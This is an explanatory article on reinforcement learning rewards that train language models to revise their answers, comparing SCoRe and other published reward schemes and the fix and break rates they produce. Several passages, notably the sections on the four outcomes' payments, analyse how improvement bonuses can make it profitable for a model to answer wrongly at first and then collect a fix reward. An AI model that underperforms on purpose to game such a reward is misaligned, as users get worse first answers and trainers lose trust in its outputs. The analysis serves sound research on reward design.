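# Rewarding a language model for improving its first answer: bonuses, penalties and the incentive to start badly

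## The two-answer setting and how it is trained and scored

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model answers a question, rereads its answer and then answers again. Anyone can prompt a chatbot to do this, and developers can also train a model to do it by reinforcement learning. In training, the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Some scoring rules add a bonus when a wrong first answer becomes right on the second try, and subtract a penalty when a right one becomes wrong. Because only a wrong first answer can lead to the bonus, under some conditions a model can score higher by getting its first answer wrong.

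We call the two attempts the *first answer* and the *revised answer*. Their scores are r1 and r2, and each is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### One question, answered twice

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper whose training method is called SCoRe, gives a short example. The model was asked what remainder (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leaves on division by 7 if n leaves remainder 2. It replaced the three factors with 4, 6 and 8, multiplied them to get 192, and gave the remainder as 1, when it is actually 3 (192 = 27 × 7 + 3). The model then received an instruction that began "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked for a corrected solution if there was one. On its second attempt, it reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

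The instruction has the same wording for every question. If the first answer had been 3, the model would have received the same instruction, and the best response would have been to keep that answer. Researchers call this *intrinsic* self-correction, meaning that the model revises without outside information about whether its first answer was right.

During training, information about whether an answer is correct goes to the training software and never into the prompt. In mathematics, an answer checker compares each answer with a stored reference answer. For programming tasks, *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses unit tests, which are short checks that run the code and inspect its output. The checker is gone once the model is in use, because users' questions don't come with reference answers. Training can therefore shape how the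 model generally revises, but the finished model receives no information about which particular answers to leave alone.

Models without special training are often bad at revising their answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 openly available models with the two-answer procedure on three benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, school arithmetic and causal inference. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang also tried five different revision instructions on 11 models, keeping the first answers fixed, and all five lowered average accuracy on the reading benchmark. The more forcefully the instructions pushed models to switch answers, the more the correct answers made wrong outnumbered the wrong answers corrected.

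### The reinforcement learning involved

In each round of training, the model *samples* a first answer, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same question can produce different answers. The software appends the fixed instruction, the model samples a revised answer, and the checker scores both. A rule then turns the scores r1 and r2 into a *reward*, which could be r1 + r2, r2 alone, or either of those plus an *improvement bonus* α(r2 − r1). The bonus is positive for a repair and negative for damage.

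The reward then has to change the model. In a *policy gradient* method the change to the model's parameters is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces text y in response to prompt x. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The number A sets how far to move, and its sign decides whether y becomes more or less likely.

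The simplest choice for A is the reward itself. This works on average but is noisy, since a question the model nearly always answers correctly produces large updates that carry almost no information. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the model's usual reward on that question, which leaves the *advantage*. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer reduces the noise without changing the expected update.

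Older methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Most of the self-correction papers instead use group-based methods, which sample several attempts at the same question and compare them. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought one of these methods, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to language models. In RLOO, each sample's baseline is the average reward of the other samples. Suppose four attempts at a question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

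The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it drops the second network, which is typically as large as the model itself, and estimates the baseline from the group's scores. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the sample being scored, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are roughly 1.73 and −0.58, still a ratio of three to one. Lambert shows that without the division the two methods agree up to a constant factor. The division gives more weight to questions where nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

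With both methods, if every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. This matters for any reward based on whether answers are right or wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing from that question under GRPO, apart from the effect of the penalty described next. The paper uses only samples with nonzero advantage for its updates.

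That penalty is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and charge the model for drifting away from it. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues use, the reward becomes

reward − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

with β setting the price of drift. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning switch the penalty off. Both Kumar and colleagues and Cho and colleagues keep it.

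RLOO and GRPO normally apply a single advantage to every token of a sampled text. If the text contains two answers and one reward covers both, every token of the first answer gets credit or blame for the second.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of rate

The model answers each question twice, and each answer is either right or wrong, so each question has four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented test of 100 questions.

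| First answer | Revised answer | r1, r2 | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1, 1 | stays right | 58 |
| wrong | right | 0, 1 | fix | 6 |
| right | wrong | 1, 0 | break | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0, 0 | stays wrong | 34 |

The last row hides a distinction, since the model may have repeated its wrong answer or swapped it for a different wrong one.

*First-answer accuracy*, a, is 60% here, which counts the 58 answers that stay right and the 2 that break. Revised accuracy is 64%. The *correction gain*, Δ, is revised accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, or 4 points. It equals fixes minus breaks, divided by the number of questions.

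The *fix rate*, ρ, is the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes, here 6 out of 40, or 15%. The *break rate*, δ, is the share of right first answers that it breaks, here 2 out of 60, or 3.3%. Many papers instead divide both counts by all 100 questions, which gives 6% and 2%. The names also vary, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses another pair for the same two rates.

| Quantity | Divided by | Example | Name in the literature |
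|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate ρ | wrong first answers | 15% | recovery rate (Zhang), correction rate (Reitich) |
| Break rate δ | right first answers | 3.3% | harm rate (Zhang), corruption rate (Reitich) |
| Fixes per question | all questions | 6% | Δ with superscript i→c (Kumar and colleagues, Cho and colleagues) |
| Breaks per question | all questions | 2% | Δ with superscript c→i (Kumar and colleagues, Cho and colleagues) |

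These rates are easy to confuse, and Kumar and colleagues do so in a single sentence. They report that, on a benchmark of competition mathematics, SCoRe raised the rate of fixing wrong answers from 9.5% to 14.5% and cut the proportion of right answers changed from 15.8% to 1.4%. The wording suggests that the last two figures are shares of right first answers, but they are shares of all questions, while the first two are shares of wrong first answers. First-answer accuracy was 52.6% before training and 60.0% after, so the break rate, the share of right first answers that the model made wrong, fell from about 30% to 2.3%.

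Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate the fix rate or the break rate. Reitich illustrates this with a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right at first and 183 right after revising. There must have been 8 more breaks than fixes. Since 9 first answers were wrong, there could have been anywhere from 0 fixes and 8 breaks to 9 fixes and 17 breaks, so the fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

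A correction gain near zero is just as ambiguous. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right both before and after revision, with no fixes and no breaks. The procedure asked it to reply KEEP or CHANGE and treated unclear replies as KEEP, so nearly every first answer stood. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right to 1,216, with 27 fixes and 31 breaks. A token limit cut short about half of its first-pass reasoning, so some of those flips may come from truncation. Training can also produce the first pattern, in which a model leaves its first answer essentially unchanged. This failure is known as *behaviour collapse*.

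### Why the same gain can mean different things

The rates and the correction gain fit together exactly:

Δ = (1 − a)ρ − aδ

revised accuracy = a + Δ = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

In the invented test, Δ is 0.40 × 0.15 − 0.60 × 0.033, or 0.04. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of paired results. Δ depends heavily on how good the first answers were, because only wrong first answers can be fixed and only right ones can be broken.

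Two of Zhang's models show how strong the effect is. Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic and Llama-3.1-70B on reading comprehension both fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers, while the small model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the large one only 5.4%. Yet revision raised the small model's accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the large one's by 1.1. This happened because the small model started at 17.4% accuracy, with 1,089 wrong answers to fix and only 230 right ones to break, while the large model started at 89.3%.

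Reitich uses the same formula to derive a break-even condition. Revision helps only if ρ is greater than δ × a/(1 − a). At 75% first-answer accuracy, the fix rate must be more than three times the break rate. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times. At that accuracy, a model that breaks more than one in nineteen of its right answers cannot raise its accuracy by revising, even if it fixes every error.

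A Δ of 4 points may come from a model that goes from 90% to 94% or from one that goes from 30% to 34%. Δ is even less informative for comparing models, because a weak start inflates it even when the models are equally good at revising. With the fix rate of 15% and the break rate of 3.3% from the invented test, a model whose first answers are right 60% of the time gains 4 points. At 30% first-answer accuracy the gain is 9.5 points, though only 39.5% of the revised answers are right, and at 90% revision loses 1.5 points.

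Trained models show the same pattern. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos. The model could fetch more frames before revising, so the setting is not strictly intrinsic. One version was rewarded for a correct final answer, with a bonus for fixing a wrong first answer. Its accuracy on the Video-MME benchmark rose from 60.3% on the first answer to 60.8% on the final one. Another version, whose training protected the first answer, rose from 64.2% to 64.5%. The weaker model therefore has the larger gain (Δ), 0.5 points against 0.3. Each version was trained only once, so this difference in Δ could easily be noise. The 3.9-point difference in first-answer accuracy is harder to dismiss, but Δ does not measure it.

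On the questions where each model chose to fetch more frames, the bonus-trained model fixed 26.6% of its errors and the protected one fixed 26.3%. As a share of all those questions, including those first answered correctly, the fixes come to roughly 17% and 13%. The second measure makes the bonus-trained model look better at correcting errors because it had more errors to correct.

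## Deciding whether rewarding correctness is enough

The simplest rewards for a model that answers twice are r1 + r2 and r2 alone. If either produces useful revision, the designer doesn't need an improvement bonus, which can encourage the model to start badly in order to collect it. Kumar and colleagues introduced the bonus in SCoRe (ICLR 2025) because they found that a model trained on correctness alone stopped revising.

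Later work by other groups has also found that models stop revising their answers under a correctness reward. The evidence for adding a bonus for improvement is weaker. In the SCoRe paper, the model solved nine fewer problems out of 500 when the bonus was removed.

### Training on examples of corrections

The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the test was 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Before any training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on first answers to 41.4% on revised answers, because revision corrected 23 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong.

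Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. They made the examples in two ways. STaR, a method from 2022, samples two-answer transcripts from the model and keeps the ones in which a wrong first answer became right. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer and a right answer to the same question into an artificial correction. They also tried adding transcripts in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table gives every result as a percentage of the 500 problems.

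| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Δ | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR plus right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT plus right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every STaR example begins with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a right answer being kept, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right reduced these errors by making the model less likely to change its answers at all. It also corrected half as many wrong answers, and with Pair-SFT no answer on the whole test went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

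The best gain, 1.8 points, comes from 27 fixes and 18 breaks, a split that chance could easily produce. It is 13 points above the untrained model's −11.2, but a model that repeated its first answer word for word would have a Δ of zero, so 11.2 of those points require no skill at correction. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between the two answers and found that the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

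Another flaw in Pair-SFT was that its examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model has to revise its own. Kumar and colleagues therefore tracked how many first answers the model fixed during training, using one unchanging set written by the original model and another written by the model in training. Fixes increased on the original model's answers, strongly for training questions and slightly for held-out ones, but fell substantially on the model's own answers. The model had probably learned to repair the particular mistakes in its examples and now made different ones. Better first answers would also have left fewer errors to fix, but Pair-SFT barely changed first-answer accuracy.

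The programming results support the same conclusion. Kumar and colleagues asked models based on Gemini 1.0 Pro to repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Pair-SFT raised the success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Success at repairing another model's errors is therefore a poor guide to intrinsic self-correction.

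### Why a correctness reward leads to copying

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model practises on first answers it has just written. Kumar and colleagues next tried the plain version, in which only the revised answer's tokens received the reward, r2. The accuracy of both answers rose together, and the gap between them stayed the same. They had expected it to widen, since nothing trained the first answer directly. The model soon changed its answer much less often, which is called behaviour collapse.

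The first answer presumably improved because the same parameters produce both answers, so the model can use what it learns about solving problems on the second try on the first try too.

An invented example shows why the reward does nothing to prevent this. Suppose one model gets 80% of its first answers right on the training questions and always copies them. Another gets 60% right, fixes half of its errors and breaks nothing, so it also ends at 80%. If the reward is r2, both models earn 0.8 per question on average, so correcting has no advantage over copying. If the reward is r1 + r2, copying has the advantage, because the first model earns 1.6 and the second only 1.4.

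The difference shows on new questions, where the corrector can still repair some errors but the copier's second answer adds nothing. Kumar and colleagues compare this with a known failure in meta-learning, where a model that should learn each new task from a few examples memorises the training tasks and ignores the examples. The comparison goes a little far, because improvements in first answers also carry over to new questions, so a copier may still be a good model even though its second answer is wasted.

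The model's starting point, along with this indifference, helps explain why training so reliably ends in copying. The untrained model broke far more answers than it fixed, so the quickest way to raise r2 was to stop changing answers, which alone would lift revised accuracy by 11.2 points. Once the model copies nearly every answer, its samples contain hardly any fixes, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in the samples.

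Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, measured how rarely models that answer questions about images correct themselves within a single response. They appended "Wait" to the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning to make it reconsider. It corrected 0.3% of the answers and changed 0.2% from right to wrong. When they prompted a model to reconsider during training, the share of corrections still stayed below 1%. In a separate run, they first taught a model the two-answer format and then rewarded only r2. Throughout that run, accuracy was nearly the same before and after the revision.

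In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and avoided it by letting the model revise only when it judged its first answer wrong.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they commit to an answer, show a milder form. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked every place where the working reached a candidate answer and compared each candidate with the next. In more than 90% of these comparisons, the model either repeated a wrong answer or confirmed a right one, and for most models fewer than 2% went from wrong to right. The 90% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that checks one right answer five times contributes five confirmations. *FoE* (2026) reports that when a reasoning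 model's first solution was wrong, between 75.4% and 82.8% of its later ones were wrong too.

Even so, Kang and colleagues found that the reasoning after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Training for such models usually rewards a correct final answer, so a correctness reward does not always reduce the correction gain to zero. It may leave a small gain that takes many tokens to achieve, since the later reasoning used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens.

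### How SCoRe trains the two answers

SCoRe has two stages. The first temporarily makes copying the initial answer a poor strategy, so the model learns to revise. The second improves both answers and uses the bonus to keep the model revising.

In Stage I, the model earns r2 for its revised answer and nothing for a correct first answer. A strong KL penalty holds the first answer close to what the base model would have written. The objective is to maximise the average of

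r2 − β₂ × KL(first answers of the model ‖ first answers of the base model)

If the penalty keeps the first answers about as accurate as the base model's, copying them can earn no more than the base model's first-answer accuracy, and any further reward has to come from fixes. The model also continues to produce realistic errors to practise on. Kumar and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β₂, to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, which is 10 and 25 times the 0.01 weight of the ordinary KL penalty on the whole output. In their runs the model kept changing its answers and Δ rose, though later work has found that such a penalty can fail on small models.

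Stage II starts from the resulting model, drops the strong penalty and rewards both answers. The revised answer also receives the improvement bonus, α(r2 − r1). Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1 and, according to their appendix, used 10 for both mathematics and programming.

According to the appendix, the first answer's tokens receive only the reward r1, and the revised answer's tokens receive r2 + 10(r2 − r1).

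| Outcome | Reward for the first answer's tokens | Reward for the revised answer's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 1 | 1 |
| Fix | 0 | 11 |
| Break | 1 | −10 |
| Stays wrong | 0 | 0 |

In reinforcement learning, the *discount factor*, γ, is the fraction of a later reward that counts towards earlier actions. SCoRe uses turn-wise credit by setting γ to 0, so the first answer gets no credit for a later fix.

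Turn-wise credit also changes what the bonus does. The payment for the revised answer rearranges to

r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α)r2 − αr1

The first answer's reward, r1, is already fixed when the model writes its revised answer, so the term −αr1 acts only as a baseline. On average, SCoRe therefore trains the revised answer exactly as if a correct one received a reward of 11 and a wrong one received 0, whatever the first answer was. A correct first answer still receives only 1, and the ordinary KL penalty keeps its old weight, so the bonus shifts the balance of training heavily towards the revised answer.

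Subtracting r1 does reduce noise. With a flat reward of 11, a model that copies its first answer would receive the full amount merely because that answer was right. With the bonus it receives 1, and the large rewards or penalties go to answers that changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues did not test the flat reward, so their experiments cannot separate the effects of the extra weight and the lower noise.

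They tried letting some of the later reward reach the first answer, with γ at 0.8 and α at 1, but the model collapsed just as it had under plain two-turn training. This is unsurprising if the first answer also earned its own reward, r1. Its total was then 0.2 × r1 + 1.6 × r2, which is 1.8 for two right answers and 1.6 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, so getting the answer right and copying it still earned the most reward. We can infer little from this run about how a large bonus would behave with the same γ.

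In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also mixed in first answers sampled from the base model, to give the model a wider range of errors to correct. They found this especially helpful in Stage II when training data was scarce.

### What SCoRe gained

On the 500 MATH problems, SCoRe's first answers were right 60.0% of the time and its revised answers 64.4%. Revision corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so the positive Δ is well supported for this model on this kind of problem.

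Most of the improvement over the base model still comes from breaking fewer correct answers. Kumar and colleagues report that Δ rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Fewer breaks account for 14.4 of those points and additional fixes for 1.2. The 1.2 points understate how much better the trained model became at fixing errors, because it had 37 fewer wrong first answers to fix.

SCoRe produced a larger gain in programming. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first answer to 64.6% on the revised one, fixing 25 wrong answers and breaking 5 correct ones. Before SCoRe training, the model went from 53.7% to 56.7%. The whole improvement from training came from revision. The trained model solved two fewer tasks on its first answer, which is far too small a difference to suggest that training harmed it.

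### How much of the gain came from the bonus

To find out which parts of SCoRe mattered, Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and tested each version on the same 500 problems.

| Version | First answer | Revised answer | Δ | Right after revision, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 322 |
| No bonus in Stage II | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 | 313 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 | 307 |
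| No freshly sampled first answers | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 | 303 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 | 292 |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 | 297 |

Without the bonus, revised accuracy is 1.8 points lower, or nine of the 500 problems. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. A nine-problem lead would be close to the usual threshold for significance if that happened on only 20 problems, but could easily be due to chance if it happened on 50. SCoRe's own first and revised answers differ in correctness on 36 problems, and two separately trained models probably differ on more. The test is therefore too small to establish that the bonus helped, although its result is what one would expect if it did.

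Without Stage I, the model solved 15 fewer problems. That difference would be statistically significant if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 60 problems, which is possible but far from certain. The evidence for Stage I is somewhat better than the evidence for the bonus, but the two are too close to rank.

These calculations account only for chance in the choice of test problems. Training the same configuration twice can also produce models whose scores differ by a point or two, and Kumar and colleagues report a single figure for each version. Repeating the training runs would do more than a larger test to establish how much the bonus helps.

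The evidence is strongest for using fresh first answers. Without them, Δ almost vanishes and the model gets 19 fewer problems right after revision. This agrees with the earlier experiment on fixed and self-generated mistakes, and suggests that a designer should make sure the model trains on its own current errors before adding a bonus.

First-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so this result shows no sign that the bonus made first answers worse. Turn-wise credit also gave the model no direct reward for making them worse. The test could still have missed a change of a couple of percentage points.

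A developer could also train a model to answer once and never ask it to revise. That model got 61.8% right (last row of the table). Two-answer training without the bonus reached 62.6%, four problems more, with roughly twice as much generated text. Full SCoRe solved 13 more problems than the single-answer model. The better argument for revision comes from a test in which Kumar and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. With 32 solutions per problem in total, sampling all of them independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each one raised it by 10.5 points.

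Results on Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters, are less encouraging for the bonus. Kumar and colleagues trained it to answer three times, splitting Stage I into two parts. At the end of Stage I, the first answer was right on 16.6% of MATH problems and the third on 23.2%, a gain of 6.6 points. Stage II then added the bonus, which is meant to preserve revision, between successive answers. The first answer rose to 23.0% but the third only to 24.0%, so the gain shrank to one point. Training improved the model mostly by making its first answer about as accurate as its third had been.

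Other groups' versions of SCoRe have also shown less of an advantage. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 63.9% of revised answers were right with SCoRe and 64.0% with plain two-turn training. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used SCoRe to retrain two open models. The models' first answers improved, but they still gave up correct answers to mistaken objections about as often as before training. Plain two-turn training on fresh answers is the sensible first run for a designer starting today. If that run ends with few changed answers and a Δ near zero, the model has a collapse that a bonus could address, and the run's revised accuracy is the baseline the bonus has to beat.

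## Setting the payment for each of the four outcomes

If plain training has left the model copying its first answer, a designer can add bonuses or penalties that depend on the scores of both answers. The designer chooses one amount for each outcome, which are staying right, correcting a wrong answer, replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and staying wrong. Some designers split the last outcome further.

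The difference between the reward for keeping a right answer and the reward for fixing a wrong one determines whether the model scores higher by starting right or by starting wrong and correcting itself. The larger the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, relative to the reward for a fix, the surer the model has to be before it changes an answer.

### Published payments

SCoRe's improvement bonus is symmetric, so it subtracts as much for a break as it adds for a fix. A one-sided bonus subtracts nothing extra for a break. Lin and colleagues used this version to train their comparison model, rewarding it with r2 plus a bonus, c, for each fix.

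CoFiRe scores revisions with a "transition utility". The model receives +1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, −1.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, −0.2 for switching from one wrong option to another, and 0 for keeping its answer. It also receives a separate reward of 1 for a right first answer, and this reward increases if first-answer accuracy drops too far.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-R1*, also train a model to answer questions about long videos. The model answers from the whole video and picks out key frames. It then answers again from those frames alone, without seeing its first answer, and finally weighs the two answers and gives a third. The final answer earns 1 if it is right. If it is wrong, it earns −1 when either earlier answer was right and 0 when both were wrong. The first answer separately earns 1 if it is right.

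*M3-AD* (2026) describes a model that inspects photographs of manufactured products for defects. The model can answer directly, or write a reflection on its initial judgement and then answer. A reflection scores 1 if it corrects a wrong judgement, −1 if it makes a correct judgement wrong, and −0.5 if the judgement stays right or stays wrong. None of these scores applies to a direct answer. A separate accuracy reward gives 1 for the correct verdict, and more for naming and locating the defect.

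In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) tell the model when its answer is wrong and let it try again. A right answer earns a reward of 1, however many attempts it took. If every attempt fails, the reward is −0.5, or −1 if the model also ignored the answer format. The exchange stops at the first right answer, so the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

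In Self-Disagreement, a method by Abbasloo and Cheng of Microsoft Research, the model answers, writes a challenge that proposes another answer, judges whether the proposed answer is right, and then gives a final answer. The model doesn't see the reference answer while writing the challenge, so the challenge can be right or wrong. Right first and final answers earn 1 each, and a correct judgment of the challenge earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right first answer or stays wrong when the challenge was right. If the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2, because the model has to find it without help.

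The table shows these designs in one notation. The second column is the separate reward for a right first answer, and the next four are the rewards for the four outcomes. The last column is the total reward for staying right minus the total for fixing a wrong first answer.

| Design | Right first answer | Stays right | Fix | Break | Stays wrong | Staying right minus fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
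| SCoRe, α = 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 | −10 | 0 | −9 |
| r2 plus fix bonus c | 0 | 1 | 1 + c | 0 | 0 | −c |
| CoFiRe | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0, or −0.2 after a switch | 0 |
| Reflect-R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, or −1 if the second answer was right | 1 |
| M3-AD, with a reflection | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Multi-attempt | 0 | 1 | 1 | cannot occur | −0.5 | 0 |
| Self-Disagreement | 1 | 1 | 1, or 2 if the challenge was wrong | −0.5 | 0, or −0.5 if the challenge was right | 1, or 0 if the challenge was wrong |

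The figures exclude rewards for correct formatting, for the ruling in Self-Disagreement and for defect details in M3-AD. They are also based on the assumption that M3-AD's accuracy and reflection rewards carry equal weight.

### What each design makes profitable

A negative number in the last column means that a wrong first answer followed by a fix earns more total reward than two right answers. Whether this teaches the model to start wrong depends on which tokens each reward trains. SCoRe has the most negative number, but it assigns credit by turn, so the reward for a fix doesn't train the first answer. CoFiRe and Reflect-R1 also assign credit by turn.

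The M3-AD reward covers the whole output, so the gap does affect the initial judgement. If the model can plainly see a defect, reporting it directly earns 1, while calling the product sound, reflecting and then reversing the verdict earns 2. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that knows its first one is wrong also knows the right one. The run with a one-sided fix bonus has the same weakness, since Lin and colleagues applied its reward to both answers. That reward also does little to discourage needless edits, because a model that changes a right answer to a wrong one loses only the point for a right final answer.

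In CoFiRe, the easiest option for the revision is to leave the answer unchanged, which guarantees a reward of 0. Reflect-R1 gives the final answer the same reward for staying right as for fixing a mistake, so the safe choice is to repeat the answer when the first two steps agree. If the first two answers are both wrong, a wrong final guess is not penalized. Self-Disagreement usually gives the highest reward for getting the first answer right and keeping it. Fixing a wrong answer gets the same reward only when the challenge didn't help.

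In multi-attempt training, a model loses little by making a hasty first attempt. Chung and colleagues intended this so that the model would explore freely while it had attempts left. The software draws the number of attempts at random from one to five and states it in the prompt, so on about one question in five the model has only one attempt and still has an incentive to get it right the first time.

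On five mathematics benchmarks, a second attempt raised the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, while a model trained on single attempts improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%. In these tests, the model is told that its first answer was wrong, which makes correction easier than intrinsic self-correction.

The effect on first answers is less clear. With one attempt, the multi-attempt model averaged 45.4% across the benchmarks and the single-attempt model 43.5%. The whole lead comes from two small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the multi-attempt model solved about six more problems in total. It scored 2.0 points lower on MATH500 and 3.6 lower on OlympiadBench. Those lower scores aren't enough to show that equal rewards harmed first answers, but the higher average is poor evidence that they helped.

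### Sizing the break penalty

Suppose a fix earns 1, a break costs β and keeping an answer earns 0, as in CoFiRe without the small charge for swapping wrong answers. The current answer is right with probability p, and the alternative with probability q. Changing the answer raises accuracy on average if q > p, but it raises the reward only if

q > βp

The two conditions coincide when β = 1. The two answers can't both be right, so q is at most 1 − p. Changing the answer therefore can't increase the expected reward once p reaches 1/(1 + β).

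| Break penalty β | To replace an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the alternative needs more than | No change pays once the current answer's chance reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 67% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |

With a penalty of 0.5, the model earns more reward on average by replacing an answer that has a 30% chance of being correct with one that has a 20% chance, which lowers accuracy. With a penalty of 2, it earns more by keeping the 30% answer, even when the alternative has a 55% chance. The symmetric bonus corresponds to β = 1, and under turn-wise credit a larger α does not change that balance.

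One good reason to set the penalty above 1 is that users' questions may be easier than the training questions. If first answers are right half the time in training and three quarters of the time in use, the model will have three right answers to break for every wrong one to fix in use, compared with one in training. If the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, a penalty of 3 in training would reproduce the balance in use. This assumes that the fix rate and break rate stay the same on easier questions, which they may not.

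Lin and colleagues chose their penalty differently. They measured how often the starting model's revisions produced each outcome, and solved for the penalty at which those revisions earned zero on average:

β = (share of fixes − 0.2 × share of swaps between wrong options) / share of breaks

The break-even value was about 1.43, which they rounded up to 1.5. At 1.43, the starting model earns the same reward from its revisions as from keeping every answer. Above that, copying every answer earns more reward than revising as the model currently does, so the model has to revise more selectively to do better than copying.

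This is a sensible check on whether training will initially push the model towards copying. But as a rule for setting the penalty, it oddly gives lighter penalties to models that break more answers. The untrained Gemini model in the SCoRe experiments fixed 23 answers and broke 79, so the formula would set its penalty at 0.29 at most, and many harmful edits would raise its expected reward. The result also depends on the questions. Lin and colleagues' starting model broke more answers than it fixed on all three of their test benchmarks, so the formula would cap its penalty below 1.

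They then varied the penalty for turning a right answer wrong. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 cut the share of questions for which the model fetched extra video frames by a third, and final accuracy fell. Still larger penalties almost eliminated fetching and lowered accuracy further, as did a larger penalty for swapping one wrong option for another. Each setting was run only once, so the small accuracy differences are uncertain, but the fall in fetching is expected from the rewards. For each right answer turned wrong, the starting model's revisions earn 0.07 less than copying the first answer would when the penalty is 1.5, and 0.57 less when it is 2.0.

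Even a penalty of 1.5 may have been too high for the test questions. On the Video-MME benchmark, the finished model fetched one round of extra frames for 424 questions, fixing 56 answers and breaking 47, a net gain of nine right answers. But with a reward of 1 for each fix and −1.5 for each break, the total is −14.5, so the model would have scored higher by never fetching extra frames. Ignoring swaps between wrong options, a penalty of about 1.2 would have brought the total to zero.

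A heavier penalty for breaks works well only if the model can avoid them without also giving up fixes. Lin and colleagues tested whether a score based on the fetched frames could distinguish fixes from breaks. The score correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of one fix and one break 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a signal that weak, the model can reduce breaks mainly by revising less.

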